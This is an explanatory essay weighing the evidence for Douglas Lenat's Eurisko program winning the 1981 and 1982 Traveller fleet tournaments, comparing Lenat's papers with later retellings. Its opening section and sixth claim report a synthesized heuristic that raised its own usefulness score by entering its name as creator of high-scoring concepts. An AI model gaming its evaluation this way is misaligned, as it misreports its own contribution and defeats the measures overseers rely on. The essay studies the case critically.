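# Evidence for Eurisko's Traveller tournament wins and its self-crediting heuristic

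## Eurisko, the Traveller fleet game and the two stories told about them

Eurisko was a computer program for automated discovery. Douglas Lenat, an artificial intelligence researcher at Stanford University, conceived it in 1976 and was running it by the early 1980s. It started from concepts and heuristics (rules of thumb) that people had typed in, and was meant to produce new ones of both kinds. Lenat tried it on subjects including elementary mathematics, Lisp programming and microchip design, but it is famous for two stories.

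In one of the two stories, Eurisko wins a wargame championship. Over the July 4 weekend of 1981, players of the science-fiction game Traveller met in San Mateo, California, to fight with imaginary space fleets, each with a budget of one trillion credits. Most brought about twenty agile ships with one enormous gun apiece. Lenat, who had never played, brought 96 ships designed by his program, most of them slow and heavily armoured, and most of his opponents surrendered within minutes. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, but Lenat won again with a new fleet. They said they would discontinue the tournament if he won a third time, and he stayed away. Johnson (1984) gave this account in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* after interviewing Lenat, and the entry on Eurisko at LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, is much the same.

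The other story is about a heuristic that Eurisko generated. In effect, Johnson wrote, it "had learned how to cheat". The program kept a usefulness score for every concept and heuristic, and Lenat noticed that this heuristic's score kept climbing. He investigated and found that it did no useful work. It picked out the new concepts with the highest scores and entered its own name as their creator.

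People retell both stories as early cases of a program exploiting the letter of its rules. In such cases, a search process does well on a written measure of success in a way that the measure's author neither foresaw nor wanted. The measure was victory under the printed rules in the tournament and the score inside the program. Lenat used similar language in *EURISKO* (1983), his journal paper on the program, calling the fleet discoveries "loopholes" and the heuristic's trick a "finessing" of the evaluation mechanism.

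### How Eurisko worked

Eurisko stored its knowledge in units. Each unit is a record for one concept, made up of named fields called slots. Lenat added 146 units by hand for the Traveller game, including one for the energy gun, a type of ship's weapon. Its IsA slot lists the gun's categories, such as offensive weapon and defensive weapon. Its AttackInfo slot points to another unit, which holds the numbers a player must roll to hit with the gun. Its MyCreator slot contains "DLenat". If Eurisko had created the unit, that slot would contain the name of the heuristic responsible.

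The scores in the second story are values of a slot called Worth, which runs from 0 to 1000. The energy gun has two such scores. Its Worth, the value of energy guns to a ship, fell from 500 to 100 because simulated battles showed that a designer could buy enough armour to make a ship immune to them. Its MyWorth, the value of the unit to Eurisko as a piece of data, fell from 500 to 400 after the program spent time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons and found little. Other things being equal, Eurisko chose to run heuristics with a higher Worth, so a heuristic that could raise its own Worth could also be run more often.

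Eurisko worked on tasks, which were small jobs such as finding some prime numbers that are also palindromes. Each task had a list of reasons for doing it and a rating based on those reasons. Each broad topic, such as games or number theory, had its own agenda, which listed its tasks by rating. Eurisko chose a topic, took the top task, and checked whether the reasons still held. If the task's rating had dropped below that of the next one, Eurisko put it back and looked at the next. It then collected the heuristics attached to the task's concept or to any more general concept, tested their conditions, and carried out the actions of those that applied until time or memory ran out. Afterwards it recorded the resources the task had used and the results it had produced. A failed task usually went back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might help it succeed.

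So far this describes a fairly ordinary discovery program, like Lenat's earlier AM, which rediscovered parts of arithmetic. The novelty in Eurisko was that heuristics were units too, so one heuristic could inspect, copy and alter another in the same way that it altered a weapon or a mathematical function. This took Lenat years to get working. In his first attempts, each heuristic had two large slots, IF and THEN, filled with Lisp code that sometimes ran to more than a page, and mechanical changes to that much code nearly always produced rubbish. He gradually split the two slots into dozens of specialised ones, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Small changes then produced sensible new heuristics often enough to be worth making.

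Lenat gives an example involving a heuristic labelled H12. Eurisko had used H12 many times, and another heuristic recommended generalizing any operator with a long record of success, that is, loosening it to cover more cases. Eurisko therefore put a task to generalize H12 on an agenda. When the task came up, Eurisko used a further heuristic to make a copy of H12 in which the conditions of the preliminary relevance test were joined by OR instead of AND, so that any one condition would do. The copy passed this test far more often than H12 did but was truly relevant no more often, so Eurisko deleted it. Eurisko also wrote a few new heuristics that would each have prevented the mistake, such as never replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, or never generalizing the slot containing that test at all. Most of these were likely to be wrong or too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each one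 only some of the time and recorded how it did. The one about AND and OR survived, as did a variant of the one about the slot.

These heuristics are synthesized, meaning that the program wrote them rather than a person. The self-crediting rule in the second story was supposedly another synthesized heuristic. For Traveller, Eurisko used the same machinery to generate fleets, simulate battles between them, and turn the differences between winner and loser into candidate design rules.

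### The fleet game

Traveller is a role-playing game from Game Designers' Workshop (GDW), a publisher in Normal, Illinois. Most of it concerns individual characters, but in *Trillion Credit Squadron* (TCS), which GDW published in 1981, each player plays a whole navy department and designs squadrons, according to the blurb at Dragonstrove's *Adventure #5*. The rules for building and fighting large ships come from an earlier Traveller book, *High Guard*. According to Traveller Wiki's *Errata High Guard*, the 1980 edition completely replaced the construction and combat chapters of 1979, and five pages of rulings in TCS count as official changes to *High Guard*. Any judgment about what a fleet could legally do depends on which of these rules were in force.

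In *High Guard*, a ship is described by a profile, a string of digits and letters that gives its size, hull shape, engines, computer, armour and weapons. Every component takes up space and costs money, and many draw energy from the power plant. Lenat counted about 50 parameters per ship with roughly ten values each, which gives about 10^50 combinations for a single ship, including illegal ones. A fleet might contain up to 100 different ships.

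Combat uses no map. *High Guard III* (McKinney 2008), a fan's draft revision of the 1980 rules, describes the steps of a round in order. Each player divides the fleet into a battle line, whose ships can shoot and be shot at, and a reserve behind it, whose ships can do neither. A die roll decides who has the initiative. The range is long in the first round, and after that the player with the initiative chooses between long and short. The players then take turns presenting a ship as a target, largest first, and the opponent announces which batteries (groups of weapons that fire together) will shoot at it. For each battery, the attacker rolls two dice to see whether it hits, rolls again to see whether the shot gets through the target's defences, and then rolls on a table for the damage. Damage takes effect only after both sides have fired, so a ship destroyed in a round can still fire in that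 round. If a whole battle line loses the ability to fire, the enemy may shoot at the reserve. Ships in the reserve can attempt repairs, which succeed on a roll of 9 or more, about 28% of the time.

Agility affects the first of those rolls. Rocky Mountain Navy's *#TravellerRPG Tuesday* (2022), a player's blog post, quotes the definition from *High Guard*, which is the energy left over after weapons, screens and computer, divided by one hundredth of the ship's tonnage and rounded down. Agility can't exceed the rating of the ship's manoeuvre drive, which is at most 6. A 1,000-ton ship with 35 energy points left over has agility 3, or 2 if its drive is only rated 2. The attacker subtracts the target's agility from the roll to hit. By the figures in Lenat's energy-gun unit, the strongest battery of that type hits on a 4 or better at short range, which two dice give 92% of the time. Against agility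 6 it needs a 10 or better, and the chance drops to 17% (ignoring size, and assuming equal computers). If the target also has a computer three models better, the attacker needs 13, which two dice cannot produce.

Armour adds to the roll on most of the damage tables, where high numbers favour the defender, but it doesn't prevent hits. All but the heaviest weapons also have a fixed penalty of 6 on those tables, so a small battery may do very little damage against thick armour. The meson gun is an exception, because its beam passes through armour and explodes inside the ship.

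The heaviest weapons are spinal mounts. A ship can have only one, and the rest of the ship has to fit around it. Rocky Mountain Navy's example is a particle accelerator that fills 5,000 tons. But a spinal mount avoids the penalty of 6 and gets extra damage rolls. A single successful shot from one large meson gun gets 17 rolls on each of two tables.

A designer can also hollow out an asteroid instead of using a metal hull. These planetoid hulls are very cheap and come with armour. A buffered planetoid has thicker walls. In McKinney's rules it wastes 35% of its volume, compared with 20% for an ordinary planetoid, but starts with 6 points of armour instead of 3. The designer can add more armour on top of that. Players called these ships "rocks".

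By the time two fleets meet, the players have already made most of the decisions that matter. They still assign ships to the two lines, choose the range when they have the initiative, and pick targets. Lenat considered most of the battles "tactically trivial". Housman (1982), who ran TCS tournaments, made the same complaint in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft of proposed rule changes, writing that tactics amounted to a two-line formation with little variation allowed. Players could also use the TCS book's statistical method for resolving combat to calculate results instead of rolling for every battery (Rocky Mountain Navy, *Wargame Wednesday*, 2013). That made the game convenient for a program, which could build two fleets, simulate the fight and learn from the result without any skill at manoeuvre.

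### Six claims that need separate evidence

The two stories contain at least six claims, and good evidence for one may have no bearing on another. For example, Housman wrote in his draft that rocks and nuclear missiles won tournaments in 1981. This is testimony from someone other than Lenat about the kind of fleet that succeeded, but Housman named no winner and mentioned no computer program. Johnson interviewed Lenat and quoted his paper, so where their accounts agree, Lenat may still be the only witness. Independent support has to come from someone else who was in a position to know, or from a record made at the time for a purpose other than telling the story.

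1. Lenat won the 1981 tournament. GDW ran the event, so a results report in its magazine, the *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society*, would count, and so would the recollections of an opponent or a referee.

2. Lenat won the 1982 tournament. This was a different event, on a University of Maryland campus, with altered rules and a new fleet. It needs its own printed result or its own witnesses, since proof of the first win is not proof of the second.

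3. Eurisko designed the fleets. An opponent could see the ships but not where they came from. Better evidence would be program files that contain Traveller units, dated output from the runs, testimony from a colleague who watched them, or a fresh run that arrives at a similar fleet. Evidence of this kind came within reach when Lenat's source code turned up in public archives, the news in *Doug Lenat’s source code for AM and EURISKO*. The claim also comes in degrees, because Lenat supplied a starting fleet and weeded the program's heuristics by hand between runs.

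4. The fleets exploited loopholes. Anyone with the ship profiles and the right edition of the rules can check whether a design gained from some odd interaction between them. Whether the interaction was a loophole, as opposed to a good idea that other players had missed, depends on what the rules' authors intended, and later corrections are a guide to that. The errata at Traveller Wiki contain one. *High Guard* let a ship put its power into dodging, under the name of emergency agility, and some players built missile ships that did so permanently, a use that the correction describes as unintended.

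5. The organisers changed the rules because of Lenat's fleet, and later asked him to stay away. Dated drafts and tournament sheets could establish the changes, though a link to Lenat would take some statement of the organisers' reasons. The request is harder to document if they made it in conversation. A letter would settle it, or an account from one of the organisers; Johnson had it from Lenat.

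6. A heuristic took credit for the discoveries of others. The ideal evidence would be the heuristic itself, in a saved copy of the program, with a MyCreator slot showing that Eurisko and not a person had written it. A log of its Worth rising would help, as would a colleague's memory of finding it. A new run in which the recovered code produced such a rule would show that the thing could happen, which is weaker than showing that it did.

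## What Lenat published about the tournaments

Lenat wrote about the Traveller fleets in three papers for the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. The fullest account is the second section of *EURISKO*, which Lenat sent to the journal in August 1982, a month after the second tournament, and revised that October. The earlier *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1982) has a shorter account of the first win. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) uses some of the fleet designs as examples of how one heuristic can be useful in many fields.

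Lenat wrote all three papers, so they can't corroborate one another. But he wrote them at different times, and some of the details changed. The journal dates the revised version of *The Nature of Heuristics* to April 1981, yet the paper describes a tournament held that July, so Lenat must have added the Traveller passage later, before the paper came out in 1982.

### Setting up the game

The 146 units that Lenat typed in gave Eurisko the rules of the game. They covered weapons, defences, kinds of damage, and the procedures that apply damage to a ship, among other things. Two stood for activities that were new to the program, playing a game and running a simulation.

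To manage the simulations, Lenat also wrote three heuristics, which checked whether a battle was over, tried to project its outcome, and detected endless loops. One method was to track the relative strengths of the two sides. If the same side was always ahead and its lead kept growing, the heuristics could declare that side the winner early. If the strengths hardly changed for several rounds, they could declare a draw. So some of the results Eurisko learned from may have been forecasts. An error in a forecast, or in the rules as Lenat typed them in, would have affected what Eurisko learned.

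Eurisko came to the game through its ordinary task system. The unit for playing a Traveller fleet battle had no examples, so a general heuristic put the task of finding some on the Games agenda. Lenat chose the Games topic by pointing to it with a cursor. Eurisko reached the Traveller task after a few tasks with higher ratings, such as working out how two-person games differ from games in general. Finding an example meant designing fleets and then simulating a battle between them.

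### From twenty large ships to ninety-six

Lenat gave the program what looked like a good starting fleet of twenty large ships, each fairly fast and moderately armoured, with some small weapons and one spinal mount. Most of the tournament entrants brought something similar. According to Lenat, the game's designers had also settled on about twenty "behemoths" after modelling the game by linear programming, a method for finding the best mix under fixed constraints. He told Johnson that he had prepared by talking to people about the game, and the starting fleet may have come from those conversations.

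From there, Eurisko worked in a loop. It changed the fleet, for example by altering the number, size or weapons of the ships, and threw out any version that broke the construction rules. It then simulated a battle, which took between 2 and 30 minutes. Next it listed the differences between the two fleets and proposed many design rules, each of which would have been enough on its own to favor the winner. It tested these rules against the records of earlier battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and violated the others, and simulated battles with those.

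If, for example, the winner had both more ships and thicker armour than the loser, one candidate rule would be to add ships and another to thicken the armour. A battle between a large, thinly armoured fleet and a small, thickly armoured one would help show which rule was better. Sometimes the results were circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Eurisko then kept all the rules involved but lowered their Worth somewhat, and tried a very different fleet next.

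The alterations were random at first. Then patterns appeared showing that it was better to have more ships, more armour, and smaller ships. Eurisko turned these lessons into specific heuristics, which limited its later alterations. Agility fell as armour rose, and spinal mounts gradually gave way to an enormous number of small missile weapons. In one run, the Traveller tasks split off into their own agenda. Days later, when Eurisko was running out of things to try, that agenda shrank and merged back into Games.

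This process could produce a sensible rule for the wrong reason. Energy guns kept losing mainly because of heavy armour, but Eurisko produced the rule that a weapon unable to hit at one of the two ranges is probably not worth having in quantity. The rule fitted the results because energy guns cannot hit at long range, and Lenat thought it a good rule even though it missed the main reason they lost.

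The papers leave unclear how much the learned rules contributed. Lenat argued that systematic or random search was unlikely to succeed because there were too many possible fleets. In a simulation of biological evolution, another of Eurisko's domains, he reported that random mutation made almost no progress, while mutation controlled by heuristics made rapid progress. He didn't report a similar comparison for the fleets. Simple trial and error, starting from the same twenty ships and with the same person checking the results, might have done much worse or nearly as well.

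### The "nearly extreme" heuristic

The most general rule Eurisko derived from the fleet designs was to choose "a nearly—but not quite—extreme solution" in almost all design situations in the game. Lenat gave three examples from the final fleet. Its main ships had agility 2, slightly above the minimum. They carried one weapon of each small type instead of none or many. The fleet had 96 ships when the limit was 100.

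Seventy-five of the 96 were ships of the main type, slow and heavily armoured. The fleet also contained a few specialists, which don't follow the rule. One was a tiny, unarmoured and extremely agile ship that, according to Lenat, no reasonable enemy ship could hit. Another was designed only to destroy such ships, in case an opponent had brought one. It had no armour, the largest possible computer, the slowest possible engines, and one enormous accelerator weapon, which was easy to aim but useless against thick armour. Lenat was inconsistent about the size of these ships, calling them "monstrous hulks" in one paragraph and giving them "moderate size" in the next.

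His papers also differ about where the tiny ship came from. *EURISKO* describes an accident in which a lifeboat was the only survivor of an otherwise awful fleet, and the enemy could not hit it round after round. Eurisko then made it a design rule to include one such ship, and a very general heuristic led it to search for something that could destroy the ship. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* uses the same ship to illustrate a heuristic for studying whatever has an extreme value of some measured property, such as agility. The two accounts are compatible, since the heuristic could have put an extreme ship into a fleet and a lucky battle could then have shown what it was good for. But an accident is weaker evidence of the program's skill than a deliberate search would be.

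### Dates and running times

According to the record in the printed unit for the energy gun, Lenat created the unit on 4 June 1981 at 16:19, a month before the tournament, so Eurisko could not have simulated energy guns before that afternoon. He made it by editing the unit for nuclear missiles, so at least one other weapon was already there. The unit that describes how well energy guns hit followed 14 minutes later.

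That date was about 30 days before the July 4 weekend. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat put the computing time at roughly 500 hours. He let the program run overnight on one or more Xerox 1100s (personal machines built for Lisp, also known as Dolphins). One machine running 12 hours a night would have run for about 360 hours in a month. To reach 500, he would have needed a second machine, some daytime running, or an earlier start with fewer units, all of which are plausible.

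In *EURISKO*, which he was writing in the second half of 1982, Lenat gave the total as 1,300 hours. That figure covers all the work up to then, including work on the fleet for the second tournament, so there is not necessarily a contradiction.

Other accounts of Eurisko put the number of simulated battles at 10,000. Dividing 1,300 hours by 10,000 gives 7.8 minutes per battle, which is within Lenat's range of 2 to 30 minutes. If all 10,000 battles took place in the first 500 hours, the average is 3 minutes, which is also within the range. The figures are therefore consistent, but this is weak evidence that they are true, because anything from 2,600 to 39,000 battles of that length would fit in 1,300 hours. All the figures may also come from Lenat, in which case the check shows only that he was consistent.

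Some of Lenat's totals were clearly rough. He wrote that Eurisko spent ten times as long on microchip design as on the fleet searches, which would be about 13,000 hours. But in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, he put his total experience running the program at 10,000 hours.

### Sixty per cent Lenat

Lenat reviewed the program's results after about every 12 hours of machine time, usually in the morning. He removed heuristics that he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded those that he "understood and liked". At that rate, he would have done about 40 reviews in 500 hours and about 108 in 1,300 hours, or fewer if he reviewed the results from several machines at once.

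For this reason, Lenat divided the credit for the win "about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko" and added that neither could have won alone. He had already given the same figures in *The Nature of Heuristics*, so they were not a response to later criticism.

Lenat never explained what the percentages measure. In *EURISKO* he credited the program with all the innovative designs and design rules, and with recognising the significance of most of them. He credited himself with recognising the significance of the rest, and with finding flaws in some of the rules that would otherwise have wasted a great deal of time before Eurisko corrected them. A reader of this description alone might expect the program to get the larger share. His 60% makes more sense if he guided much of the search in his morning sessions. Each time he rewarded a heuristic, he changed what Eurisko was likely to try the following night,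 so the later designs partly reflected his judgment, even if the program generated every one of them.

The later paper, *EURISKO*, keeps the numbers at 60 and 40, but its wording is more favourable to the program. In 1982, Lenat wrote that the tournament's rules had changed to reduce the design oddities that "EURISKO (working with the author) found". The corresponding sentence in *EURISKO* omits the words in brackets. The sentence crediting the program with all the innovative designs is also new in the later paper.

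In other passages, Lenat claimed less for Eurisko. *The Nature of Heuristics* lists the heuristics that Eurisko discovered separately from those it created together with one or more people. The first list includes the preference for armour over agility and the "nearly extreme" rule. The second includes the idea that a small agile ship could let a player restart a battle indefinitely, which Lenat noted made the difference between first and second place. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, he described a type of fighter that Eurisko had come upon more or less by accident, without properly appreciating its significance.

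Lenat's account, if accurate, supports the claim that Eurisko generated the unusual designs with a person regularly selecting among them, but not the stronger claim, common in retellings, that the program worked out the winning fleet by itself.

### Six opponents in San Mateo

The 1981 tournament had six single-elimination rounds, and each winner's fleet returned to full strength for the next match. According to Lenat, nobody connected with the program had played the game or seen it played.

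Lenat described a typical battle against a fleet of 20 large ships. In the first exchange of fire, most of the enemy ships sank one of his 96 ships each, about 15 in total, while his fleet sank about 5. That left 15 enemy ships against 81 of his. The second exchange left 11 against 70, and two more left 1 against 46. The fifth destroyed the last enemy ship.

Having more ships helped because each ship had only one spinal mount, so a fleet of 20 could not sink many more than 20 ships in an exchange, however powerful its guns. The enemy also lost one of those guns with each ship, while Lenat could lose 15 ships and still have 81.

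The later figures fit this picture less well. In each of the first two exchanges, the enemy sank about three of Lenat's ships for every four it had. At that rate, Lenat would have lost about a dozen ships in the third and fourth exchanges together, but in his account he lost 24. His fleet also became more effective. It sank one enemy ship for every 20 ships firing at first, and later about one for every 13. Damage from earlier exchanges might explain both changes, or the numbers may be approximate.

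A more serious difficulty is that, by Lenat's account, none of his opponents fought such a battle to the end. Lenat reported in 1982 that the first resigned after one exchange of fire. The second did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot. The next ones gave up during the first or second round of combat, and the finalist surrendered without fighting. Most of his matches lasted a few minutes instead of the usual 2 to 4 hours.

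Yet Lenat called the five-exchange battle "the most common one in all EURISKO'S battles during the tournament". The two statements can't both be literally true. Perhaps he meant that most matches began this way, and took the rest from simulations. Or he may have been thinking of the point he makes in the same sentence, that his specialist ships never had to leave the rear. Either way, the figures after the second exchange cannot be a record of tournament play.

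The final was different because the opponent had a similar fleet, with heavy armour, low agility and few large weapons. But he had no tiny fast ship, and nothing that could hit one. Lenat explained that if the battle went badly for Eurisko, he would leave only the tiny ship in the front line and withdraw the others to the reserve for repairs. The opponent would be unable to hit the tiny ship, so the repairs could continue until the whole fleet was ready to start again. Lenat could repeat this until a battle began to go his way, then let that one run to its end. The opponent did a few calculations and gave up.

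If this is right, the most famous ship in the fleet won the final without entering combat. A person also had to present the threat, which is consistent with Lenat listing the restart idea as joint work. This doesn't establish whether the rules would have allowed him to carry out the threat.

Lenat described the other finalist's fleet, which had come through the other half of the draw, as similar to his own but "not so extreme". So at least one other entrant had arrived at the same general idea, apparently without Eurisko. This agrees with Housman's recollection that rocks and nuclear missiles did well that year. It also weakens the more dramatic versions of the story, although Eurisko may have taken the idea further than anyone else.

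The two main accounts differ on several points:

| | Lenat, *The Nature of Heuristics* | Lenat, *EURISKO* |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | About 500 hours | 1,300 hours by late 1982 |
| Ships in the fleet | 93, with a limit of 95 | 96, with a limit of 100 |
| Small agile ships | A couple | One |
| Losses in a typical battle | About a third of the main ships | 50 of 96 ships after four exchanges |
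| Third and later opponents, before the final | Resigned during the second round | Resigned during the first or second round |

The two accounts of the losses may be consistent. In the later one, Lenat has lost 26 ships after two exchanges. If all of these were among the 75 ships of the main type, he had lost about a third of them (35%), so the earlier figure may refer to the point at which opponents gave up. The figures for the size of the fleet conflict, and at least one must be wrong, because both papers describe the same fleet. Lenat used its size both times to illustrate the "nearly extreme" rule. He did refer readers to the complete fleet listing in GDW's magazine, where they could check the number.

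### Loopholes

Lenat wrote openly about the kind of discovery Eurisko had made, and his clearest example concerns crews. In his account of the rules, a hit on the crew reduces it to the next power of ten below its current size, so 370 people become 100, and 82 become 10. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first crew hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship at full strength, while a second would have left 10.

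Most ships in the fleet had about 50 batteries of weapons, exactly one of them a laser. Lenat wrote that the laser was useless in combat and was there to absorb damage, which it could do because of the game's "somewhat unrealistic" scheme for deciding what a hit destroys.

In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat traced two more tricks to a single heuristic, which is to take anything that has two inputs of the same kind and see what happens when both inputs are the same thing. In arithmetic, this turns multiplication into squaring. In Traveller, where a carrier normally transports fighters into battle, it led to the idea of a fighter that is its own carrier. Each fighter would get just enough travelling and launching equipment to reach the battle, and would then discard it. Lenat called this a very powerful tactic and wrote that it led the publishers to change the rules. Neither of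 his descriptions of the 1981 fleet mentions such fighters, but both leave about 18 of the 96 ships unexplained, so the fighters could be among them.

The other trick was to let warships double as fuel tenders, the ships that carry fuel for the rest. Lenat wrote that the rules required a minimum share of the fleet's tonnage to stay behind as tenders. If the tenders were also warships, they could change places with damaged ships from the front. By his account, the rules explicitly permitted this, but players had done it only in desperation, near the end of a battle. In *EURISKO*, Lenat described the fuel requirement differently, writing that ships holding at least 10% of the fleet's fuel must be able to refuel and process fuel. He did not mention keeping them out of the fighting, and a ship could satisfy that rule from the front line. Without a requirement to hold ships back, there was much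 less for the trick to get around.

Lenat wrote in *EURISKO* that the program had found "anomalies, fortuitous interactions among rules, unrealistic loopholes" that the game's designers had not foreseen. He did not present these as military knowledge, and few were likely to apply to real ships. He didn't think this was a fault, since the aim was to win the tournament, and he even thought the lack of realism had helped. Most players applied rules of thumb from real life, so they built reasonable fleets of the kind the designers expected. Eurisko had no common sense and so had few preconceptions about what a good fleet should look like. This is a fair point about the search, although Lenat started Eurisko with a fleet as conventional as anyone's.

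Lenat also qualified the achievement indirectly, by explaining why he thought Traveller suited the program. He believed automated discovery worked best where people had done little exploring, and he counted the tournament game among the fields with "as yet no human experts". If so, Eurisko's opponents were not yet experts. Lenat's statement that the win made Eurisko the ranking player in the United States rests on one event in a game less than a year old.

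In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1983) examine the broader question of why the two programs seemed to succeed. They begin with AM's inability to discover new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Lenat had gone further in *EURISKO*, writing that AM's success now looked more like a fluke. AM made small changes to short pieces of Lisp code, and this happened to produce useful mathematics because Lisp and mathematics are so closely related.

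In the three journal papers, Lenat took back none of his claims about the tournaments, but he made a similar point about the fleets. He wrote that the step in which Eurisko turned battle results into design rules used no new techniques, and that its apparent power came from a well-chosen representation that especially suited rules for designing TCS ships. Much of that representation was in the 146 units he had entered by hand.

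## Interviews, press accounts and later retellings

After 1983 other writers told the tournament story, but Lenat remained their source. None of the six main accounts published between 1984 and 2009 quotes an opponent, a referee or anyone from GDW about the tournaments. The details still changed a good deal, and by 2009 Lenat was describing a fleet unlike either of the two in his papers.

### Johnson's interview

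Johnson, a freelance journalist, spoke to Lenat three years after the first tournament and got some new testimony, mainly about the organisers' threat to end the event. He inferred the other players' view rather than reporting it from them, writing that the fleet "must have seemed bizarre" to them.

Johnson's account is also the earliest of these to put the number of simulated battles at about 10,000. In *EURISKO*, Lenat gave the length of a battle but not the total number. His closest figure was "many tens of simulations", which he said had shown how easily armour defeated energy guns. Lenat presumably supplied the figure of 10,000 in the interview, though Johnson doesn't attribute it to him.

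Johnson seems to have turned Lenat's illustration of a typical battle into a real match. He wrote that the first battle of the tournament was typical, and that in four rounds of fire the opponent sank 50 of Lenat's ships and lost 19 of its own 20. Lenat gave these figures for a typical battle, without tying them to a particular opponent. In his 1982 account, the first opponent resigned after a single exchange of fire. Anyone who takes Johnson's article for an independent report will therefore think there is a score for that match.

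### Drexler's book reaches the players

K. Eric Drexler retold the story in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a popular book mainly about nanotechnology. He presented the wins as an example of "the power of a human/AI team" and stated the 60/40 split plainly. For this passage he cited only Lenat's articles in *Artificial Intelligence*. Drexler wrote that the other contestants laughed and then lost in each year, whereas Lenat had written that experienced players "jeered" at both fleets.

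Drexler also included the threat to cancel the 1983 tournament, which *EURISKO* does not mention. He may have read about the threat in Johnson's account, which had been published by then, or heard about it from Lenat.

Some Traveller players then learned the story from Drexler. *HG Starships*, a set of Traveller mailing list messages collected by DaMommio, Pugliese and colleagues, includes one from a player who copied out the passage he had found while reading Drexler's book to learn about nanotechnology. In the forum discussion *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, players reposted a July 1997 newsgroup message that has Drexler's passage directly below a list of the 1981 ships.

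The ship profiles in that message are much better evidence than the narrative below them, because anyone can check the profiles against the fleet that GDW printed in its magazine. The narrative comes from Lenat by way of Drexler. A page written by Traveller players can therefore look like independent testimony when part of it repeats Lenat's account.

### How the slow ships became agile

The largest early change in how the fleet was described came in press coverage of Cyc, the project Lenat began in 1984 to give a computer common sense. Hiltzik (2001) wrote in the Los Angeles Times article *Birth of a Thinking Machine* that Eurisko had won in 1981 with "a small, nimble fleet". *AI Reboots* (2002), in MIT Technology Review, described Eurisko as "outmaneuvering its rivals' lumbering battleships" with agile little spacecraft that nobody else had thought of.

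Calling the 1981 fleet "nimble" is nearly the reverse of what Lenat described in 1983. His opponents had the agile ships that year, though the runner-up's fleet was much like his own. The 1982 fleet fits the description better, because most of its ships were very fast and had no armour, so someone may have merged the two years.

The agreement between the two articles does not make the description any more likely to be right. Both describe the same demonstration, in which Cyc asks whether "anthrax" means the band, the bacterium or the disease. Both also call Lenat an "intergalactic admiral", though he had claimed only to be an honorary admiral in the Traveller navy. These overlaps suggest that one article drew on the other or that both drew on the same interviews, since two writers are unlikely to make the same unusual mistake independently.

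A third article from this period, Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002), mentions "pesky flotillas of lightly armed ships". This is more accurate, at least in that Lenat's ships carried many small weapons and hardly any large ones. The article is also the earliest of these accounts in which damaged ships "commit suicide" so that the fleet can manoeuvre better, a detail that Lenat's 1983 description of the second tournament does not include.

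Both Hiltzik and Stanford Magazine did look for independent opinions, but about Cyc. Each consulted Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist who had tested Cyc himself and found its knowledge patchy. When he asked it whether people can run, for example, it seemed to get stuck searching its database. Readers could therefore set Lenat's claims for Cyc beside those of someone who had tried it. For the tournament they had only Lenat's side. (The two articles disagree even on the date of Pratt's test. Hiltzik put it in 1984, the year Lenat started Cyc, and Stanford Magazine in 1994, which is far more plausible.)

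The description of the ships as agile then appeared in the players' own discussion. In *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, one participant tried to correct the Technology Review passage by pointing out that the runner-up had a similar fleet. But he kept the mistaken description and credited the runner-up with "numerous agile little spacecraft" as well. Another participant explained that the slow, armoured ships were used in 1981 and the fast, unarmoured ones in 1982.

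### What Lenat remembered in 2009

Malcolm Gladwell interviewed Lenat for a 2009 New Yorker article about how underdogs win. Lenat told him that Eurisko had chosen an enormous number of small ships "with powerful weapons but absolutely no defense and no mobility". He said that the ships "just sat there" and that one hit would sink any of them.

No fleet in Lenat's papers matches this. The lack of mobility is roughly right for 1981, when his main ships were slow but thickly armoured, and the lack of defence fits 1982, when most of his ships were very fast but had no armour. Neither fleet relied on powerful weapons. In 1981 only a couple of specialist ships had one, and Lenat wrote that players jeered in 1982 because his fleet "still had no large weapons" even though the new rules had made them cheaper. He did remember how the battles went, with the enemy sinking ship after ship but never enough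 of them.

It isn't surprising that Lenat combined the two fleets 28 years later. The mistake doesn't cast doubt on whether he won, but it is a reason to be careful with details he first mentioned in late interviews. For example, according to Gladwell, Eurisko ran for ten hours a night for about a month on a hundred computers at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, which would be about 30,000 machine hours. In 1982 Lenat had put the total at roughly 500, on one or more machines.

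Later summaries have mixed the versions further. One widely circulated online summary describes stationary, lightly armoured ships with many small weapons. The small weapons come from Lenat's 1983 account and the immobility from what he told Gladwell, but the light armour contradicts the 1981 design, which was heavily armoured.

In the table, an asterisk marks the earliest of these accounts to include a detail.

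| Account | Fleet | Program's part | Opponents' reaction | Simulated battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenat, 1983 | 1981: slow, heavily armoured*; 1982: fast, unarmoured* | 40% of the credit* | Jeered*; many resigned* | No total |
| Johnson, 1984 | 1981: slow, heavily armoured | 40% of the credit | Most surrendered within minutes | About 10,000* |
| Drexler, 1986 | "Strange-looking" in 1981, very different in 1982 | 40% of the credit | Laughed, then lost | No total |
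| Hiltzik, 2001 | 1981: small and nimble* | Took in the rule book and found loopholes | Not described | No total |
| MIT Technology Review, 2002 | 1981: small, agile ships | Beat all comers; no human share mentioned | Not described | No total |
| Stanford Magazine, 2002 | Lightly armed flotillas; damaged ships destroy themselves* | "Parsed the rule book"* and produced the designs | Not described | No total |
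| Gladwell, 2009 | 1981: immobile, undefended, powerful weapons* | Worked without advice* | Laughed, then complained to the judges* | No total |
| LessWrong | Not described | Ran overnight; Lenat removed and added heuristics | Not described | "Many" |

### Several hundred players

Cade Metz's 2016 Wired article, *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense*, opens with the 1981 tournament. Metz describes "several hundred game nerds" in a banquet hall, playing at rectangular tables covered with paper pieces, with a bracket on the wall showing who would meet whom. He names no witness for these details in the opening. Cycorp, the company Lenat founded to develop Cyc, has reproduced the opening on its website.

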